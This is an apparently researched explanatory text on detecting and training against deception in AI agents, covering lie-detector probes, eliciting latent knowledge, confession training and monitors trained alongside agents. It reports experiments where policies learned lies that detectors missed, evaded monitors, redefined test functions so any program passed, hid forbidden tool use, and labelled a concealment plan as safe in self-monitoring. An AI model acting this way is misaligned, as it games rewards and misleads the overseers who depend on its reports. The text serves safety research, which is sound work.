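A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. To train one, developers collect transcripts that they know to be honest or deceptive, run the model on them and record the activations. They then look for a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. The model itself stays the same. For a transcript x, *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses the score

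s(x) = w · h(x) / κ + b,

where h(x) is the list of activations at one layer, w holds a weight for each of them, κ is a fixed scaling factor and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b to minimise the average of

log(1 + e^(−y · s(x))),

where y is 1 for a deceptive transcript and −1 for an honest one. A deceptive transcript that scores 3 contributes only 0.05 to this average, while one that scores −3 contributes 3.05. The sigmoid function from the model of raters' choices then turns the score into an estimated probability of deception.

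Developers have to set a threshold for this probability, above which the detector flags an output as a lie. The true positive rate is the share of lies that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest outputs that it flags. (For human raters, the false positive rate was the share of wrong outputs they accepted, which is the opposite kind of mistake.) Lowering the threshold raises both rates. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a random lie scores higher than a random honest output. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

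In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.993 for an 8-billion-parameter model. The table applies the detector's approximate error rates to 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are lies.

| False positive rate | True positive rate | Lies flagged | Honest outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 68% | 68 | about 10 |
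| 1% | 91% | 91 | 99 |
| 10% | 99% | 99 | 990 |

Even with a detector this accurate, a rater who rejected everything it flagged at the middle setting would reject more honest outputs than lies. A flag is more useful as a reason to look closely, if the rater has evidence to check.

In the CUDA example, the rater may have nothing to inspect when the detector flags a log, but the flag can still help because it lets the rater score two identical logs differently. Suppose the rater gives a log without CUDA −5 if the detector flags it and 1 if it doesn't. If the detector has a true positive rate of t and a false positive rate of f, then on average a hidden failure scores 1 − 6t and honestly stopping after the drivers scores 1 − 6f. The next table uses the first two settings of Cundy and Gleave's detector and assumes it works equally well on installation logs.

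| Chance that CUDA installs | What the agent does | True return | Apparent return, 68% detection | Apparent return, 91% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop after the drivers | 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 50% | Install, errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Install, errors hidden | 3 | 3.96 | 3.27 |
| 10% | Stop after the drivers | 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 10% | Install, errors logged | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
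| 10% | Install, errors hidden | −3.4 | −1.67 | −2.91 |

The stronger detector leads to the best policy in both cases. It makes the agent stop when CUDA will probably fail, which no level of suspicion could do. The weaker detector succeeds only in the second case.

This calculation assumes the model knows about the failure. An agent that discards its error messages may, like the raters, never see them, and then a probe could at most reveal that it discarded them. The calculation also assumes the agent doesn't change its behaviour to suit the detector. Training tends to produce such changes, so Cundy and Gleave tested what happens when a lie detector influences the labels.

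### Training with detector-assisted labels

In Cundy and Gleave's method, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector (SOLiD), careful labellers first check a small number of answers, which are used to train a lie detector. The detector then screens the remaining answers. Careful labellers review the ones it flags, and cheaper labellers, who prefer a lie if they don't recognise it, judge the rest. Giving ordinary raters a lie detector and asking them to investigate what it flags amounts to the same method, with one person doing both kinds of labelling.

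To test it, they used commercial language models to write DolusChat, a data set of about 65,000 examples. Each contains background information for an AI assistant, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the assistant's log shows that an app recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies that any incident occurred. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the information in the conversation.

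Cundy and Gleave trained the policy on 90% of the examples, used 5% to train the detector and set its threshold, and kept 5% for the final evaluation. The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reward was 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. The researchers converted these rewards into simulated preferences with the sigmoid formula, so an undetected lie was preferred to the truth about 73% of the time. The same formula gives 12% for a detected lie, though Cundy and Gleave report about 5%.

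They then trained the policy in two ways. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is an online method, meaning the policy learns from its own new answers. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is an offline method that learns only from the labelled pairs in the data set. The policy can therefore discover a kind of lie that is rare in the data set when trained with GRPO, whereas DPO gives it no feedback on any new answers it writes.

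When the detector caught less than about 70 to 75% of lies, GRPO produced policies that deceived the user in over 85% of their answers, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of those lies. When it caught more than 90%, the policies were mostly honest. DPO policies stayed below 25% deception at realistic detection rates, and their deception rose gradually as the detector got weaker. The table shows three of the trained policies and the model before this training.

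| Training | Share of data-set lies the detector caught | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama model) | not applicable | 22% |
| GRPO with a strong detector | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO with a weak detector | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original model, shown in the first row, already gave deceptive answers fairly often, typically when the background information described outsiders forcing it to lie or when the lie was harmless. So a DPO policy with 15% deception was somewhat more honest than the model it came from, even though most undetected lies in its training data had been preferred to the truth. The differences between the low deception rates are uncertain because GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with people only 91% of the time.

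### Why catching a third of lies was not enough

If every lie were equally easy to detect, a much weaker detector would have been sufficient. With a detection rate of d, a lie earns on average

2 · (1 − d) − 1 · d = 2 − 3d.

A lie earns more on average than the 1 point for the truth only if the detection rate, d, is below one third. At 70% detection, a lie should earn −0.1 points on average, so honesty should score much higher.

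But some lies are easier to detect than others. Suppose the detector catches 90% of one kind of lie and 10% of another, and the first kind makes up three quarters of the data set. Its overall detection rate is 0.75 · 90% + 0.25 · 10%, or 70%. A policy that tells only the second kind gets caught 10% of the time and earns 1.7 per lie. The reward for lying depends on the detection rate for the lies the policy learns to tell, which can be much lower than the average over the data set. This is why the observed threshold is so much higher than a third.

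The policy can find undetected lies only if the reward model can distinguish them from detected ones. The reward model never receives the detector's scores, so it has to learn from examples which lies won their comparisons. At 70% detection, the roughly 58,500 training pairs contain about 17,500 undetected lies, but at 99% they contain fewer than 600. Cundy and Gleave tested this explanation by training a second reward model directly on the rewards of 2, 1 and −1, which made it better at recognising undetected lies. Developers normally want a better reward model, but this one made the detector less effective. Honest policies appeared only above about 75% detection, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model in the same comparison.

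Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's accuracy explains everything. As the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the reward model recognised rose only from about 35% to 55%, while deception rose from about 25% to 90%. Such a sudden change isn't surprising, though, because a policy that maximises reward switches completely once some kind of lie scores even slightly higher than the truth, as the agent in the CUDA example did at its own thresholds.

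The other important factor was how closely the policy had to stay to a reference model, in this case the original model after some training on the preferred answers in the data set. GRPO maximises

reward − β · D,

where D, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the policy's answers differ from the reference model's, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Under the penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their rewards. In the invented example, the hard-to-detect lies earn 0.7 more than the truth. If the reference model told such a lie once in 1,000 answers, β = 0.1 would increase the odds by a factor of about 1,100, so that the policy lied about half the time. With β = 1, the factor would be only 2.

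The experiments showed the same pattern. With a detection rate of about 70%, deception fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave increased β, and rose to about 90% when β was below 0.05. With 90% detection, changing β made much less difference. They suggest strong regularisation as a safeguard, but note that developers of reasoning models have been using ever smaller values of β. The safeguard also requires a reference model that is already fairly honest, because staying close to a model that hides its failures preserves that behaviour.

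The detector was still somewhat useful after training. Lies from the policy trained against the weak detector scored just below the alarm threshold, but many still scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check for this kind of adaptation.

These tests ran the detector on the original model's activations while that model read the new policy's answers. Training could therefore change the answers but not how the original model represented them. A probe that reads the policy's own activations would lack this protection, and the experiments don't show how well it would work after training.

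### Detectors compared with random checks

Random inspections have an advantage over a detector because they are equally likely to catch every kind of lie, so the one-third threshold applies to every lie. But when lies are rare, most of the budget goes to inspecting honest answers.

Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies. Cundy and Gleave estimate that 300 known lies are enough to train a detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. Finding those 300 takes about 3,000 random checks. The detector then flags 9,600 lies and 5,400 honest answers, and carefully checking these brings the total to 18,000 labels. Using all 18,000 labels for random checks would catch only 15% of lies, and the average reward for a lie would still be 1.55. Random checks would need more than 40,000 labels to remove the incentive to lie. With the detector, the average reward for a lie is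 −0.4, provided the policy doesn't learn which lies the detector misses.

Developers could save even more by penalising every flagged answer without a review. In Cundy and Gleave's main experiment, this would save 48,600 careful labels. In preliminary tests, results were similar to those with reviews when the detector caught 80 to 90% of lies, but deception increased again above 90%. At those higher settings, the detector also flags many honest answers. Penalising them discourages honesty and, as Cundy and Gleave point out, gives the reward model more information about what triggers the detector.

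All these results come from simulated raters who follow a fixed formula. The careful raters usually prefer the truth to a detected lie but sometimes choose the lie by chance, and the cheap ones favour undetected lies at the same rate however obvious the lie is. Real raters would catch some lies the detector missed, become careless if they came to trust it, and disagree with one another. DolusChat also lacks a measure of how useful an honest answer is, so the experiment leaves out the main reason for having cheap labels. Cundy and Gleave expect detection rates, exploration and regularisation to matter on other data, but don't expect the exact threshold to be the same.

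The review stage is the hardest part to transfer to partial observability. A careful labeller of DolusChat can compare the answer with the background information. But if the detector flags a CUDA log that shows nothing, and nobody recorded the commands, a careful labeller has no more to check than a cheap one. The labeller would have to treat the flag itself as evidence, and the detector's false positives would directly affect the reward.

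### When the model may not know it is wrong

Wen and colleagues give a reason to doubt that good results on prepared lies will carry over to the errors that RLHF encourages. Besides their human study, they tested whether a probe could find the trained model's wrong programs. They started from a method that had achieved an AUROC of 99.3% on a backdoored model, which earlier researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when the prompt contained a certain trigger.

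That method needs only two examples, in which a person asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI and the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. The difference between the model's activations on the two examples gives a direction for scoring new text. Wen and colleagues replaced the simple projection onto that direction with a small neural network and searched for the best layer and training settings. The probe worked well on the backdoored model, but on their own RLHF-trained model it was not much better than guessing, even with the best settings they found.

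One explanation is that the probe measured the wrong thing. A question about being helpful might produce activations that resemble those of a model carrying out its backdoor but have nothing to do with an ordinary programming mistake. Another explanation is that the model didn't represent its programs as wrong. A backdoored model has to detect its trigger to act on it, so its network must contain information about the coming flaw. But a model rewarded for passing two easy tests can learn a style of program that passes them without representing whether the program would fail a third. Wen and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and the bugs that Chandna and colleagues reported in its training code make it even harder to know how typical the model was.

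If the second explanation is right, no lie detector could have solved the problem, because an unwitting error is not a lie. In DolusChat, by contrast, the prompt contains the fact that the answer contradicts, so the model has access to it. This may also explain why results for small models differ so much. Cundy and Gleave's detector had an AUROC of 0.981 even on a model with 1 billion parameters. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested linear probes on deceptive arguments that models had written. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70 to 80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion and over 90% on versions trained for reasoning. Larger models may represent more of what they get wrong, which would make detectors more useful for them.

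Test models trained to lie can also mislead researchers because they may not actually be lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. It might have changed its belief, or learned to produce the sentence by reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* that many existing test models don't meet this requirement, so detectors' successes and failures on them are hard to interpret. Most of the seven model families they examined showed only limited evidence of the hidden belief. They built 13 reasoning models for which they verified the belief in the written reasoning.

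A model can also conceal a great deal without stating anything false, as noted in a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. A detector that scores assertions can't catch an agent that discards an error message and doesn't mention it. The chatbot that recommended the $950 dishwasher without mentioning a cheaper one also made no false statement. Raters could ask a direct question, such as whether any command failed, and run the detector on the answer. The detector could then catch a model that lies to hide the omission, but only if someone thinks to ask the right question.

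### Truth or the expected answer

Developers also need to be sure that a probe measures truth, rather than something that usually accompanies it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how easily the two can be confused. In the experiment, the prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1. When a user asks for it, the model should tell an ally the true number and a rival the other one. Jayabahu trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with rewards until it gave every rival in the test a false answer.

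He then trained a probe to read the true number from the model's activations, using only conversations with allies. In those conversations, the true number is always the same as the answer the task calls for, so the probe could track either. With rivals, the two are opposites. When Jayabahu applied the probe to conversations with rivals, its AUROC for the true number was 0.006, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, recovered the true number from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. A developer who had only the first probe might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to suppress the truth.

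The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding rivals. The number was also written in the prompt, so the probe may just have found a stored copy. In versions where the models had to infer the answer, none that Jayabahu tested reliably deceived rivals. But the argument about labels doesn't depend on any of this. If truth and the expected answer agree in every training example, the labels can't determine which one the probe has learned.

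To separate truth from expectation, developers need cases in which the model gives a false answer and someone knows the true one. In RLHF under partial observability, these cases are the failures that raters don't notice. A few full inspections can supply some of them, with the drawbacks discussed earlier. Where no inspection can establish the truth, developers have only examples in which truth and expectation agree.

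### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), before researchers had probes good enough to encounter it. Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond. The AI may rely on a representation of the tampering to predict that video, but a person who watches the video sees nothing wrong.

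Developers could add a second component, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" To train the reporter, people watch videos of simple situations and supply the answers. The developers hope for a direct translator, which reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond. They might instead get a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe after watching the video.

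| Situation | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, camera intact | Empty vault | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, camera tampered with | Diamond | No | Yes |

If the training examples include only the first two situations, both reporters answer everything correctly. A researcher who proposed a solution under the name TurnTrout explains that both therefore minimise the training loss. If the third situation also appears and people label it based on the video, the human simulator fits the labels better, so training favours it.

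The human simulator reports the rater's belief, the B in Lang and colleagues' model. Asking such a reporter about a CUDA log would be pointless, since its answer would contain only what the rater already thinks. The hard part is to find a training signal that favours the direct translator. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, in which ARC invited solutions, explains why developers can't simply write one. The AI may describe the world with different concepts from ours, and nobody knows how to translate between the two. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge.)

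The *ELK prize results* describe a strategy, given an honourable mention, that compares two worlds with identical videos. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator must give the same answer in both worlds because a person would see the same thing. Developers could therefore reward a reporter for answers that change with what really happens. But a reporter could also earn this reward with untrue answers, by letting them vary with some irrelevant difference in the predictor's state.

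### What is possible after an impossibility theorem

The problem remains open. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally and proves two negative results. In the paper, an answer is honest if the AI considers it the most probable one. The evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. An AI that always gives the evaluator's best guess is called an evaluation simulator, a more general version of the human simulator.

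The first result applies when an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern. For example, a rater might always assume that a silent CUDA log is innocent. In that case, every AI that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator, because an honest AI loses reward whenever the evaluator is wrong.

The second result is that even with perfect feedback throughout training, training may produce the evaluation simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data. The proof relies on the same ambiguity as the diamond example. Honest and simulated answers earn exactly the same reward in training, so choosing by reward alone doesn't favor either. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to judge whether programs are correct. Even if a human engineer labels every training program correctly,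 the AI may learn to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict. These predictions would differ only on a program with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The second theorem shows only that dishonesty may result. Some training methods might favour honesty for reasons other than reward, for instance because reporting what the model already represents is simpler than simulating a person. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that use the AI's internal state as well as its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues name feedback from interpretability tools as future work, though Jayabahu's experiment shows that such tools can face the same ambiguity. The formal model also assumes that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables, so it leaves out the problem of translating between their concepts.

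*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how strong the current evaluator is. The model would learn how weak and strong oversight differ in what counts as a good answer, and developers would then ask it to answer for an ideal evaluator. This uses disagreements between evaluators that ordinary training would average out. However, no training example includes an ideal evaluator, so the model might extrapolate to the truth or to the judgment of an expert who is still fooled by a tampered camera.

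Experiments have mostly studied an easier problem, in which researchers already know what the model is hiding. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it. One model adapted its replies to a female user while claiming not to know the user's gender. The researchers gave an AI auditor tools for finding the secret. Reading the model's internal activations helped, but the best results in every setting came from writing the beginning of a reply and letting the model complete it. These results show that an auditor can sometimes uncover information a model denies having, but not that developers could recognise the right answer if they hadn't planted it.

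### Training models to confess

The simplest way to learn what a model knows is to ask it, but more capable models don't necessarily answer more honestly. On *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy, larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, improved honesty most with prompts that encourage it and with fine-tuning on general examples of avoiding deception. Training models to report their own lies raised their average honesty from 27% to 52% in five settings that differed from the training data. Such training appears to work only if it includes questions on which the model would otherwise lie, because there is nothing to correct in answers that are already honest.

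In *Training LLMs for honesty via confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) separated the reward for honesty from the reward for the task. The model completes a task and receives its usual reward, then writes a confession that reports whether it followed its instructions. Another language model scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting a failure doesn't reduce the task reward. Four of the researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained.

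This separation makes the judge's job easier. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of true confessions, because they point to the command that caused the problem, and 60% of false denials, because it often overlooks that command. Confessing then earns the higher average reward for the report, 0.95 against 0.6, even though the judge misses more than half of the hidden failures. A critic in the CUDA example had to expose over two thirds of hidden failures, because its reports had to outweigh what the agent gained by hiding errors.

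The judge still needs some evidence. If nobody recorded the commands, the judge might accept a denial that fits the log at least as readily as a confession that doesn't. Confession training would then favour reports that match what the judge expects, giving the model the same incentive as the human simulator. An admission of failure may be more believable than a boast, but rewarding the model for being believed also encourages it to invent confessions if the judge accepts them too easily.

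In one experiment, Joglekar and colleagues trained a model with a weak grader that checked whether each line of a text had the required number of words. The model learned to trick the grader, which became worse at recognising wrong answers as training went on. Meanwhile, the share of wrong answers that the model confessed to rose to almost 100%. RLHF creates a similar situation, since training had rewarded the model for fooling its evaluator without anyone telling it to. But the researchers didn't run the same training without confessions, so it's unclear how much of the honesty came from the confession reward.

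The main evaluations are harder to interpret. The model, GPT-5-Thinking, already confessed fairly well before this training and improved somewhat afterwards. The researchers attributed its incorrect confessions to confusion or ambiguity and found no deliberate omissions before or after training. The improvement may therefore come from more thorough reports rather than greater honesty. The tests also put little obvious pressure on the model to lie in its confession. Wang and colleagues tried a similar idea, a specially marked section in which the model should always tell the truth, on models with stronger incentives to lie. It did no better than training the model to be honest in general.

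Even a perfect confession leaves the original reward unchanged. An agent that hides a CUDA failure and then admits it still gets a better rating for hiding the error than for logging it, so training keeps reinforcing the hiding. Developers could use the confession to correct the rating, which in the earlier example would lower the score for a hidden failure from −2 to −5. But confessing would then lower the agent's reward by 3 points, far more than the 0.35 it gains from an honest report, so it would do better to deny everything. To keep confessions honest, developers have to use them in ways that don't reduce the confessing model's reward, such as finding out which tasks need better logs.

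## Monitors trained alongside the AI

Confession training depends on the agent's own account of what it did. A monitor is a second AI that reads the trajectory and makes its own report. In the CUDA example, it would read the agent's commands and report the option that discards error messages. The developers would then subtract a penalty from the agent's reward. Unlike a critic in a debate, a monitor can change the reward without first persuading the rater.

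With a monitor, the reward for a trajectory τ becomes

R_obs(O(τ)) − λ · m(τ),

where R_obs is the score for the observation, m(τ) is the misconduct that the monitor finds in the full trajectory, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A hidden failure and an honest decision to stop can now receive different rewards even though they leave identical logs. But the policy also learns from the monitor's mistakes.

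### How a fixed monitor loses accuracy

Developers can test a monitor on a collection of transcripts, freeze it and then start training the policy. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that such a test is a poor predictor of how well the monitor will work during training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model redefine the function that runs the tests, so that any program passed. Without a monitor, all ten training runs ended in this cheating. The researchers then added a much larger model, Qwen3 235B, which read each program and triggered a penalty for any that looked suspicious, but most runs still ended in cheating.

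However, the cheating programs looked different. The share with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% without the monitor to 29% with it, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. The monitor missed cheating slightly more often when these features were present, but each correlation was very weak (about −0.03), so no single trick explains the evasion. The evasion also worked on monitors the model had never encountered. In three of the runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the monitor used in training and by 30 to 34% for three other monitors. Replacing a monitor late in training may therefore recover little of the lost accuracy.

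Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor that knew the truth but gave the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time. It worked at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. A cheating program earned 3.5 points for compiling and passing but lost 3 points nine times out of ten, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt earned about 1.25. The policy could not raise the score for cheating by rewording its programs, because the monitor's errors were random. Real monitors make systematic errors, so, as with lie detectors, the error rate that matters is the one on the outputs the policy learns to produce.

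A heavier penalty suppressed more of the cheating, but in 40% of runs of the strictest version, the model collapsed into giving only wrong answers that kept its monitor score low.

Fixed monitors can still work if developers choose them well. Four monitors did about equally well on the initial test, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. On two further tasks, Wong and colleagues combined a more capable monitor with a lower alarm threshold and easier training problems. In medical conversations, the model agreed with patients' mistaken diagnoses no more often than a model trained without a reward for agreeing. In short biographies, the rate of invented detail fell by 86 percentage points. These results come from one small model, and the researchers warn that better monitoring cannot replace a well-designed reward.

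### A game with three participants

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Hanxiao Li and colleagues propose training the monitor alongside the agent so that it can adapt to new tricks. They describe the training as a game between the two, with a verifier as referee.

First, the agent produces a trajectory τ and receives a reward R_obs(O(τ)) based only on the observation O(τ). The monitor then reads both the trajectory and the observation and writes a report k, which either makes a specific accusation against the agent or states that the monitor found no deception. The verifier, which does not learn during training, checks the report against the record and scores it V(τ, O(τ), k). The monitor's payoff is V, and the agent's is R_obs(O(τ)) − λ · V.

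A perfect verifier, written V*, would score reports as follows, where c is a positive constant that serves as the scoring unit.

| | Correct accusation | "No deception" | False accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deceived | +c | −c | −c |
| The agent was honest | not possible | 0 | −c |

The monitor therefore gains from exposing deception but loses from reporting deception that didn't occur. Li and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which the monitor writes the highest-scoring report for every possible trajectory and the agent chooses its best policy in response. This includes trajectories the agent never produces, because the penalty it would receive for them deters it. Li and colleagues call an equilibrium faithful if the monitor always reports correctly and the agent never deceives.

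### When honesty pays

Theorem 1 assumes a perfect verifier and at least one honest policy π* among those with the highest true return. Every equilibrium is then faithful if each deceptive policy π satisfies

λ · E_π[max_k V*(τ, O(τ), k)] > Δ(π) − Δ(π*),

where Δ = J_obs − J is the evaluation error and E_π is the average over the trajectories that π produces. The left side is the average penalty when the monitor reports as well as possible. The right side is the extra evaluation error that the deceptive policy obtains. In words, the penalty must exceed the gain from deception.

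In the CUDA example with p = 0.5, p_hide = 0.5, r = 1 and c = 1, hiding errors has an evaluation error of 1.5 and honest logging has none. If the verifier counts every command that discards error messages as deceptive, whether or not the installation fails, the theorem requires λ to be greater than 1.5. With λ = 2, hiding errors earns 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 and honest logging still earns 3.5. Any λ above 1 would be enough here, but the theorem requires more because it ignores the true return that hiding errors loses. If the verifier counted only hidden failures, which occur in half of the episodes, the theorem would require a λ above 3.

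Theorem 2 allows for a verifier that makes mistakes. Let ε be the largest difference, over all trajectories and reports, between the verifier's average score and the perfect score. The monitor stays honest if

ε < c / 2.

The limit comes from trajectories on which the agent was honest. A report of "no deception" should score 0 there, and a false accusation should score −c. If scores can be off by up to ε, the correct report scores at least −ε and the false one at most −c + ε, so the correct report is certain to score higher only if c > 2ε. For example, if c = 1 and ε = 0.4, the correct report scores at least −0.4 and the false one at most −0.6. If ε = 0.6, the correct report could score −0.6 and the false one −0.4, which would train the monitor to make false accusations. When the agent did deceive, the intended scores for right and wrong reports are 2c apart, which leaves more room for error.

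The penalty also has to be larger when the verifier is unreliable. The condition becomes

λ · Σ [P_π(τ) − P_π*(τ)] · [max_k V(τ, O(τ), k) − ε] > Δ(π) − Δ(π*),

where P_π(τ) is the probability of τ under π, and the sum runs over the trajectories that are more likely under π than under π*. In the CUDA example, the verifier might score a correct accusation as low as 1 − ε, and the theorem subtracts another ε for penalties that an honest agent might receive by mistake. To satisfy the condition even in this worst case, λ · (1 − 2ε) must exceed 1.5.

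| Verifier error ε (with c = 1) | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 7.5 |
| 0.49 | 75 |

The earlier choice of λ = 2 is no longer safe when ε is 0.4. In the worst case, hiding errors earns 4.5 − 2 · 0.6 = 3.3, while honest logging earns 3.5 − 2 · 0.4 = 2.7.

Both theorems guarantee that the agent is honest, but not that it does what is best for the rater. The agent still chooses the honest policy with the highest apparent return. A very suspicious rater can therefore lead it to attempt a CUDA installation that will probably fail, and because the agent logs the errors, the monitor has no deception to report. The agent can also still write the unwanted verbose report in the NumPy example, since that isn't deceptive either. The penalties discourage deceptive inflation but not overjustification. To remove both, developers would have to use the monitor's findings to correct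 the rating.

### From the game to language models

Li and colleagues approximate the equilibrium by letting the monitor learn faster than the agent. For each batch of trajectories, they update the monitor several times, have it write new reports and then update the agent once. They prove that an idealised version converges to an equilibrium, assuming, among other things, that each learning process has a single stable end point that it reaches from any start, but they acknowledge that convergence in practice is an open problem. One difficulty is that the monitor is trained only on the current agent's behaviour. Once deception becomes rare, the monitor sees few new examples and could get worse at detecting kinds of deception it used to catch.

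The monitor has to support each accusation with a quotation of the suspicious behaviour, one or more quotations of evidence and a sentence that connects them. A program similar to the one that checked quotations in the QuALITY debates rejects the accusation if any quotation does not appear in the record. A language model, Qwen3-8B, then reasons about whether the quotations support the accusation and gives a score between −1 and 1. Only positive scores affect the agent, because otherwise it would earn a bonus whenever the monitor accused it falsely.

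The experiments used three tasks. In the role-play, the agent has a job and a private work log that describes something it did wrong. For example, it is a software engineer who deliberately left backdoors in a client's code, and the client now asks why the website was hacked. In SearchQA, the agent answers factual questions and has a tool called Insider Lookup, which returns the correct answer, but the tool's documentation forbids using it. In WebShop, the agent buys products that match a request and has two forbidden tools that make this easier. The reward in SearchQA and WebShop depends only on the answer or the purchase. In the role-play, a reward model reads everything, including the private log, so that task tests poor judgement of the evidence rather than missing evidence.

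The agents were Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4 to 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues compared their game with ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) on the task reward and with four other methods. The first mixed in general safety training, the second used a fixed monitor that gave only a verdict, the third trained the agent to monitor its own reasoning, and the fourth used the game's written reports and verifier but left the monitor untrained. The table shows deception rates in the role-play.

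| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.3 ± 8.8% | 80.9 ± 16.8% | 69.0 ± 29.5% |
| Ordinary RL | 93.4 ± 5.5% | 76.7 ± 16.3% | 30.9 ± 19.5% |
| RL with safety training | 92.5 ± 4.0% | 75.6 ± 14.2% | 18.1 ± 18.6% |
| Fixed monitor, verdict only | 86.7 ± 7.8% | 80.0 ± 7.0% | 80.1 ± 13.7% |
| Self-monitoring | 87.9 ± 11.4% | 86.2 ± 7.7% | 73.7 ± 21.8% |
| Untrained monitor, written reports | 60.4 ± 37.1% | 22.4 ± 29.4% | 96.6 ± 7.2% |
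| Game with trained monitor | 6.3 ± 17.1% | 9.4 ± 18.9% | 7.2 ± 17.7% |

The paper does not define the ± figures. They are larger than the averages in the bottom row, which would fit a few very deceptive answers among many honest ones.

The next table shows how often the agent completed the other two tasks without using a forbidden tool.

| Method | SearchQA, Gemma-3-4B | SearchQA, Qwen3-8B | WebShop, Gemma-3-4B | WebShop, Qwen3-8B |
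|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.0 ± 0.01% | 0.0 ± 0.01% | 0.0 ± 5.7% | 0.0 ± 2.9% |
| Fixed monitor, verdict only | 0.0 ± 0.01% | 35.1 ± 0.4% | 17.2 ± 11.0% | 76.6 ± 8.1% |
| Untrained monitor, written reports | 21.3 ± 0.4% | 37.6 ± 0.4% | 0.0 ± 5.7% | 80.5 ± 7.7% |
| Game with trained monitor | 38.2 ± 0.4% | 47.4 ± 0.4% | 67.2 ± 12.2% | 85.9 ± 7.1% |

The game did best in every column of both tables, but its lead varied widely. In the role-play, it beat the best alternative by 54 points for Gemma-3-4B but by only 13 and 11 points for the Qwen models. For Qwen3-8B on WebShop, it beat an untrained monitor by 5 points, which is less than the spread of either score.

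The other monitors' failures support the case for adaptation. With the verdict-only monitor, deception in the role-play first fell, then rose as agents found ways around it. They denied what they had done, blamed innocent causes, or admitted the act but called it an accident. Self-monitoring could fail outright. One agent, playing an accountant who had deliberately caused a client's tax audit, planned in its private reasoning to conceal this. In its own monitoring note, it then praised the plan as honest and labelled it safe.

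On SearchQA, fixed monitors sometimes increased concealment. After ordinary RL, Qwen3-4B used Insider Lookup in almost every episode and hid this from the user in 7.4% of them. With the verdict-only monitor, it still used the tool in almost every episode and hid this in 24.0%. With the untrained written-report monitor, it hid its tool use in 48.5%. In the game, both tool use and concealment fell to zero.

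### How far the results can be trusted

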